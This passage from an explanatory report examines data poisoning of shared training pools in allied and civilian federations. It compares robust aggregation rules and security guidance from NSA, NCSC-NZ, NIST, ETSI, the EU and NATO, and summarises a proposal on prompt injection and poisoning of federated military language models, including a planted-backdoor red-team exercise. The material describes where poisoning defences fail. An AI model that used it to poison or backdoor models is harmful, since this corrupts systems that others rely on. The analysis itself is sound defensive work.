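| Centred clipping, equal weights | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted by size | 15.6 | 16.1 |

Centred clipping shrinks any update that lies too far from a reference point instead of discarding it. With equal weights, both robust rules stopped most of the attack, but the model became much less accurate because the centre's data were missing. Missing data did even more harm relative to the attack for heart disease. When the largest hospital attacked, the model trained with the median lost 19.1 points from the missing data and none from the attack.

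Malkani advises curators to ignore an ally's size when filtering updates, though they can still weight by size when averaging the updates that pass. This limits what a large ally can do but also gives more influence to small allies whose data may be less reliable.

An average score across members can also hide harm to one of them. In the heart disease group, an attack within the normal range lowered the worst-served honest hospital's score by 9.5 points with median aggregation, but had almost no effect on it with plain averaging. An alliance should therefore test the shared model separately on each member's data.

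Despite these risks, leaving the group was often worse than staying. A hospital that stayed out lost up to 34 points of accuracy on its own heart patients, and a skin centre lost up to 42. The exception was the group that one centre dominated through a weighted median, where the other centres lost less than one point by leaving.

### An honest member that looks like an attacker

Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest members draw their data from the same distribution, but allies that fight in different places don't. Verma and colleagues note that in a coalition some labels may be missing altogether at some sites, which can greatly reduce a shared model's accuracy.

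*FLARE* (2025) warns that robust rules can penalise honest contributors with rare data because their updates look like statistical anomalies. Malkani measured this effect in groups with no attackers. On the heart data, the median gave the smallest hospital about half an equal share of influence. On the skin data, the largest centre was the one reduced to about half, because its updates were further from the rest. The shared skin model's accuracy was 49.6% with plain averaging, 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum.

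Centred clipping almost avoided this loss, at 49.4%, because it reduces a distant member's influence without removing it. But it gave less protection than the median in the breast cancer group. When the largest region attacked, the study's measure of accuracy fell by 8.7 points with clipping and 3.6 with the median.

Plain averaging may be the better choice if the main danger is wrong labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when contributors' data differ enough and the attacker can change only labels, no rule can improve on the error of plain averaging by more than a constant factor. The proof concerns overall learning error, so it does not show that averaging protects against backdoors. An attacker who can alter the updates directly could still ruin a plain average.

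The most difficult case is when only one member has encountered a new weapon. Suppose one ally has photographed a new missile launcher and labelled it correctly, but the other four have never seen one and their models classify it as a truck. The vote is then four to one for "truck". By SafeNet's formula, no single corrupted member could have changed that result, but the result is still wrong. A model trained on the merged data might have learned to recognise the launcher from that ally's pictures.

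A dishonest ally that labelled ordinary trucks as a new launcher would also be alone in its answer. No rule that relies on agreement can distinguish it from an honest ally whose answer no other ally shares.

The alliance could ask for evidence from outside the pool, such as another member's intelligence on the launcher or a joint inspection of the original footage. Once members confirm the pictures, they could add them to a trusted reference collection. Until then, the curator could refer a lone dissenting vote to a human analyst, particularly if the dissenter is the only member with experience of that theatre. Doing so would also let a corrupted member waste analysts' time.

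Another option is to use more than one model. Konstantinov and colleagues cite work by Mingda Qiao on sources that cover different scenes but label them by the same rule. When some sources are corrupted, a learner can still find a good model for each honest source, but not a single model that is good for all of them. An alliance could similarly let each member adapt the shared model to its own theatre, but this would do little for an ally that encounters the new launcher for the first time.

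If a robust rule does suppress an honest member's knowledge, the alliance may not notice. Stricker and Bermbach (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied small groups of organisations that lost a participant during training. When the participants' data differed greatly, the evaluation understated the real loss. Similarly, if the only ally with pictures of the launcher leaves and takes its test images with it, the remaining tests will contain no launchers and so can't show whether the model recognises them.

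## What the published security protocols require

Whether an alliance uses any of these defences depends on what its members have agreed and what their own laws require. Governments and standards bodies have published a good deal about protecting training data, most of it since 2025, but little of it is binding.

### Advice, standards, contracts and laws

Guidance is advice from a body with relevant expertise. An organisation can ignore it without breaking any rule, though it may have to explain itself after an accident. A technical standard sets out requirements precisely enough to test whether a system meets them, but it is voluntary until a contract or law makes it compulsory. A contract term binds the parties that signed the contract, while a law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it.

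The same requirement can take all these forms in turn. Suppose a cyber agency recommends that contributors sign their datasets. A standards body then specifies the signature format, the five members of the illustrative alliance write that format into their agreement, and one member's parliament requires its armed forces to use it. If that member then sends unsigned images, it breaks its own law, whereas at first it would only have ignored advice.

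Agreements between states are harder to classify because many, including the August declaration between Britain and Ukraine, create no legal obligations. Ukraine's Resolution No. 310 is law, and it works partly through contracts, since each user of the data must sign an access agreement.

### What the cyber agencies advise

The most detailed official advice is "AI Data Security", which NSA published in May 2025 with two other American agencies and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Canada, the other member of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, did not co-author it. The intended readers include defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but they are not required to follow the advice.

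Its ten recommended practices fall into five groups:

- To know where data came from, use authoritative sources and keep a signed, append-only record of changes.
- To detect alterations, check hashes in storage and transit, and sign each version of the data.
- To keep intruders out, use trusted computing infrastructure, access controls, encryption, certified storage devices and secure deletion.
- To protect privacy, mask sensitive details or use methods such as federated learning and secure multi-party computation.
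- To keep up with new threats, repeat the risk assessment regularly.

Half of the ten practices are about keeping intruders out, and none involves checking that a picture labelled "truck" shows a truck. NSA recommends such checks later in the document, including anomaly detection and filtering before every training run, but does not explain how to reconcile them with the privacy methods it also recommends. With federated learning, one of those methods, the curator cannot see the images it is advised to inspect.

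Later research casts doubt on NSA's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples an attack needed, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data helped the attacker.

NSA also urges organisations to consider requiring anyone who supplies them with datasets or models to provide a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a member that has not noticed an intruder could honestly sign it.

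The NSA's most concrete rule is to check the training database's certificate before each run, and to abort the run and audit the database if the check fails. An alliance that adopts this rule should decide beforehand who may restart the training, and on what evidence. The check can also fail because somebody forgot to renew the certificate, and an attacker who could not alter any images might still invalidate the certificate and delay a model that troops are waiting for.

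NSA considers it impractical to prescribe precise filtering methods for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers often train on web data, and calls the work "a best-effort endeavor". A pool of 100,000 images is much easier to filter. If the members allowed anyone to see all the pictures, one person could look through them in about 140 hours, at five seconds each. That person would probably catch most of the tanks labelled as trucks, but would miss retouched pictures of trucks with correct labels.

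### The eight-nation guidance

A wider group of countries issued advice on AI supply chains in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) began as an Australian publication, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States helped revise it. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC-NZ, released its copy on 6 March.

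The revision added a section on quarantine, under which organisations should store outside data on isolated systems, test it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to their internal systems only after it passes. An alliance's curator could treat every delivery this way, although testing each batch separately can miss a backdoor that takes effect only in combination with other members' images.

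NCSC-NZ warns more clearly than NSA does that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication. It also warns that testing a model against a reference dataset is worthless if someone has poisoned the reference data too.

For allies, the advice on dealing with suppliers may be more useful than the technical advice. Organisations should put security requirements in their contracts, which could include a right to audit the supplier. Suppliers should report incidents when they discover them. Each AI system should also have a bill of materials, a list of its components, including its training data. An alliance can ask for all of this because it knows all its contributors, unlike people who scrape the open web.

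The guidance overstates the evidence when it says that joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". It links to "AI Data Security", which explains how such attacks work but identifies no victim. NIST does list real cases. Besides the attack on Tay, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could submit, so these cases provide little evidence about the risk from a named ally.

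### Technical standards

NIST's main contribution is a common vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives each type of attack a code, and the eight-nation guidance uses these codes to identify attacks. The March 2025 edition was still current in November 2026, although NIST had planned to update it every year.

The NIST document is a classification and sets no requirements. It helps a curator judge a supplier's promises because it describes the limits of each defence. Filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and cites a proof that some attacks on a whole subgroup, such as every vehicle of one type, are impossible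 to rule out.

NIST is developing more practical guidelines. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including training and test data. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The overlays will be optional for most users, since NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

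The closest thing to a testable set of rules is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), European standard EN 304 223 from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It assigns duties to developers, to system operators and to data custodians, who control access to the data and are responsible for its integrity. An AI system can have several custodians, so each member of an alliance could be one. The curator could be both a custodian and a developer.

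Several of the requirements bear on poisoning:

- Developers, operators and custodians shall keep an inventory of their assets and control the versions.
- They shall check and sanitise data, and do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.
- Developers shall keep an audit trail that covers their datasets, and publish hashes of any model components that they release.
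- Developers shall document where they obtained public training data and how they used it.
- Developers and operators shall prepare and test plans for handling incidents and for recovery.

Under the standard, each party's duty to check data depends on its access to that data, so a curator who receives only model updates has to do very little checking.

ETSI says developers who use public data should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. It explains that developers will probably discover poison only after training, "if at all", and will then need to find out whether a reported attack affected their own data. ETSI sets no equally specific minimum for data from a named partner, but an alliance could easily extend the rule to data supplied by its members.

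ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Estonia's version took effect within weeks, according to EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) records Slovenia's adoption in January. Wired-Gov reports that Britain will align its code of practice on AI security with the standard. National adoption adds a standard to a country's catalogue but does not oblige firms to follow it.

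Standards for the provenance of whole datasets are less mature. NCSC-NZ says that methods for showing every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development. It refers readers to CycloneDX, an existing format for a model's bill of materials. C2PA's standard covers individual files rather than whole datasets.

### What European law covers

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. It does not specify a method or an acceptable level of risk.

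Following ETSI's standard would not automatically satisfy this duty. EU law presumes that a product complies with a law if it meets a harmonised standard, meaning one the European Commission has formally linked to that law. EVS's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no directive or regulation.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A target-recognition model trained by five defence ministries would therefore fall outside the Act. If one of the ministries also used the model to protect a civilian airport, the Act would cover that use.

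Duties also differ among civilian alliances. Hospitals that train a diagnostic model together will often be building a high-risk system, because the Act classifies many medical devices as high-risk. Credit scoring is also high-risk, but the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, a common reason for banks to pool their records.

### NATO's rules for shared data

NATO wants its members to share more training data. Its plan for digital transformation calls such cooperation "vital" and promises an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, in which allies, companies and researchers would share and label data. The Data Strategy for the Alliance, which NATO approved in February 2025, sets out principles for the ecosystem. Under these principles, allies keep control of their data, and the originator of each dataset decides the rules for its use.

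One of the strategy's seven principles is that data should be "trusted", meaning that users can assess their integrity. The strategy does not explain how users would do this, and it does not mention poisoning. A separate data quality framework, which NATO (2025) describes as guidance, is meant to help allies prepare data for training AI tools reliably and securely.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 is more binding. NATO (2026) expects its own bodies to follow the strategy and advises member countries to do so, but it becomes mandatory for any country that joins a federated network for NATO-led operations or political and military consultation. Its principles include secure supply chains for software and hardware, faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography, and standardised data labelling. These rules would cover a pool that ran on such a network but not a separate arrangement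 between two governments.

"Labelling" means something different here than it does in machine learning. A NATO security label shows how secret a file is and who may see it. According to NATO, the standard STANAG 4774 covers these labels, and STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind them to the data. A picture of a tank could therefore have a valid security label even if its training label is "truck".

The binding standard could still help against poisoning. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) gives the standard's purpose as attaching metadata to information consistently, across organisations and throughout the information's life. An alliance could use it to attach the training label, the annotator's identity and a record of edits. NATO already includes both standards in a profile for Federated Mission Networking, its framework for connecting allied networks, and NATO's *SDoT Labelling Service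 2* describes a product that creates and verifies the labels. Neither source shows that anyone uses the standards for training data.

### A proposal for allied language models

In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) consider allied countries that train a language model together through federated learning. They propose two countermeasures in which people work with AI.

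The technical countermeasure is a wargame. "Red team" language models attack the shared model, "blue team" models devise defences, and military experts review the results. Once the defences are good enough, other models monitor the deployed system and refer serious problems to people. On the policy side, experts define the security needs, language models draft rules and look for gaps in them, and policy experts check the drafts against defence standards. An oversight committee then approves the final rules.

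Lee and colleagues report no experiments and focus mainly on prompt injection, but one of their four threats involves poisoning. A dishonest member mixes false claims into its local data, and these spread to the other members through its model updates. They propose a few measures against this, such as validation checks and source reviews.

A red team that does not know the trigger would struggle to find a backdoor. Joint exercises could be more useful for testing the allies' procedures. In the five-member illustration, one member could plant 250 images of marked tanks in a copy of the pool without telling the curator's staff. The alliance would learn how many of the images the curator found, how long the warning took to reach everyone, and whether the logs led to the right member.

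### Which attacks the controls would stop

The table lists the seven ways poisoned data can enter a shared pool, with the most relevant published control for each. "Prevented" means that the poison would not reach the model if everyone followed the advice.

| Who corrupts the record (illustration) | Most relevant control | Published by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy who stages what sensors see | Documented methods for collecting data | NCSC-NZ | Untouched |
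| Someone who controls a public source | Hash of each file, with a record of its source and date | NSA, ETSI | Prevented if the hash is older than the change, otherwise made traceable |
| An annotator or contractor | Signature by the person who makes each change | NSA | Made traceable |
| An intruder in storage or transit | Hashes and signatures, with no training if a check fails | NSA | Prevented |
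| An intruder or spy inside a member | Access controls, and a signature on the delivery | NSA, ETSI | Made traceable, perhaps only as far as the member |
| A member acting in bad faith | Signature and certificate from the supplier | NSA | Made traceable |
| The curator, or someone who works there | Append-only record that no single party can secretly change | NSA | Altered records made traceable, unfair rejections untouched |

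The table leaves out screening, which applies to every row. Depending on the attack, screening catches anywhere from almost none of the poison to nearly all of it. Access controls may also stop some intruders before they reach a member's data.

The controls are strongest against outsiders who tamper with files after a member has signed them, a problem that ordinary cybersecurity already handles well. Against insiders, they mostly help investigators after the model has failed. The prospect of an investigation may deter a member that values its place in the alliance, but it will not deter an intruder who wants that member to take the blame.

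Voting and robust aggregation could limit the damage from poisoned data that gets past these controls. NSA and NCSC-NZ recommend combining several models, though NCSC-NZ adds that this may be impractical for lower-risk systems. ETSI does not require it.

### What common standards would add

Even a control that only makes an attack traceable works better if all the members apply it in the same way. Suppose again that three members have bought images from a vendor that labelled a certain tank as a truck, and one of them discovers the mistake. The other two may have cropped their copies, which a search for the original hashes would miss. If every member has recorded the vendor's name and the purchase date in the same format, the other two can still find the affected images with a simple search. A member that kept this information in a contract officer's email may never realise that its images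 are affected.

Common standards would also make the members' claims comparable. "We screened the data for poison" could mean that a member ran a detector with a 40% success rate or that two people looked at every picture. The NSA would like suppliers to describe their filtering methods and provide test results. A shared form could require the name of the detector, its settings, its false alarm rate and the attacks used to test it.

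Rules on reporting incidents may be the most valuable addition to an alliance's agreement, because a poisoned model stays in use until someone warns its users. ETSI requires developers to tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve, and NCSC-NZ wants suppliers to report incidents on discovery. Neither sets a deadline in hours or covers a contributor's duty to warn other contributors. An alliance could add both, and it should promise not to treat a prompt report as an admission of guilt, or members will have a reason to keep quiet.

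### Objections to common standards

Most of these documents are written for a single organisation that buys from suppliers, but allies are both suppliers and customers of one another. A company can demand an audit of a vendor and switch vendors if refused, but a defence ministry can hardly do the same with an ally's. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, also warns that a "one-size-fits-all" approach to AI data could focus too much on one element of that data. These are good reasons to adapt the documents, and ETSI's roles are flexible enough for that. NATO's network rules also show that states will accept common requirements as a condition of joining. But none of the documents settles who is responsible when several members' data contributed to a failure, so an alliance would still have to decide that itself.

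A certificate is also only as reliable as the certifier. A government certifying its own data may be lenient, while an inspector from another member may see secrets. ETSI recommends independent testers, who would need security clearance from everyone involved. ExecutiveGov reports that NATO gave its AI and data review board the task of developing a certification standard, but the standard was meant to check compliance with NATO's principles of responsible use, a much broader question than whether a dataset is poisoned. The most realistic certificate would cover a member's procedures, such as whether annotators sign their work and whether the logs are complete. An inspector could verify these on a small sample without seeing the whole collection.

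If every member follows the same standard, they may all share the same flaw. An attacker who knows that the whole alliance uses one detector needs to defeat only that detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of poisoned images. If their misses are independent, only 9% of the poisoned images get past both, while running the same detector twice still misses 30%. Using both also raises the false alarm rate to about 4% if each detector wrongly flags 2% of clean images. Similarly, a weakness in one compulsory signature scheme would expose all five members at once. A standard can reduce this risk by specifying what evidence members must provide and letting them choose different tools.

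The isolated servers, certified storage and outside testers needed for compliance cost about the same whether a country contributes 10,000 images or 60,000, so the smaller contributor could pay six times as much per image. Lee and colleagues leave the effect of unequal resources and technology to future research. CEPA suggests that NATO could exclude members from joint initiatives if they do not meet agreed standards. Excluding a poor country on the front line from a training pool could be self-defeating, because it may have pictures that nobody else can get. It would make more sense for richer members to pay for the equipment, or for the curator to quarantine the data and do the checks itself.

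Standards can also arrive too late. NTSA's *NATO Needs to Speak One Data Language* (2025) quotes a speaker, Cushman, who complained that soldiers may wait five or six years for a system and then find it out of date and incompatible with what they have. Poisoning attacks change much faster than that. A standard that named a particular detector would soon be obsolete, but agencies will still need to record a picture's source, annotator and edits. Common standards therefore suit records and incident reports well, but detection methods are better left to guidance that agencies can revise quickly.

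### Signs of adoption

There is little public evidence that anyone applies these rules to shared training data. The Estonian and Slovenian catalogues list the ETSI standard, which shows that it is available, and a companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms to it. NATO's digital strategy lists several indicators of progress, including the integration of security controls and participation in leadership programmes, but none of them measures the integrity of training data.

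Outside experts' recommendations suggest that much of the groundwork has yet to be done. The Atlantic Council advises organisations to compare their existing security practices with each type of AI data and identify the gaps, a step that would normally come before an audit. CEPA proposes that NATO's strategic commands test common standards in training and exercises. None of these documents reports the result of an audit or exercise on a pool of training data. Armed forces may have carried some out in secret, but hospitals and banks have less reason to hide theirs, and military alliances could use a published audit of a civilian pool as a model.
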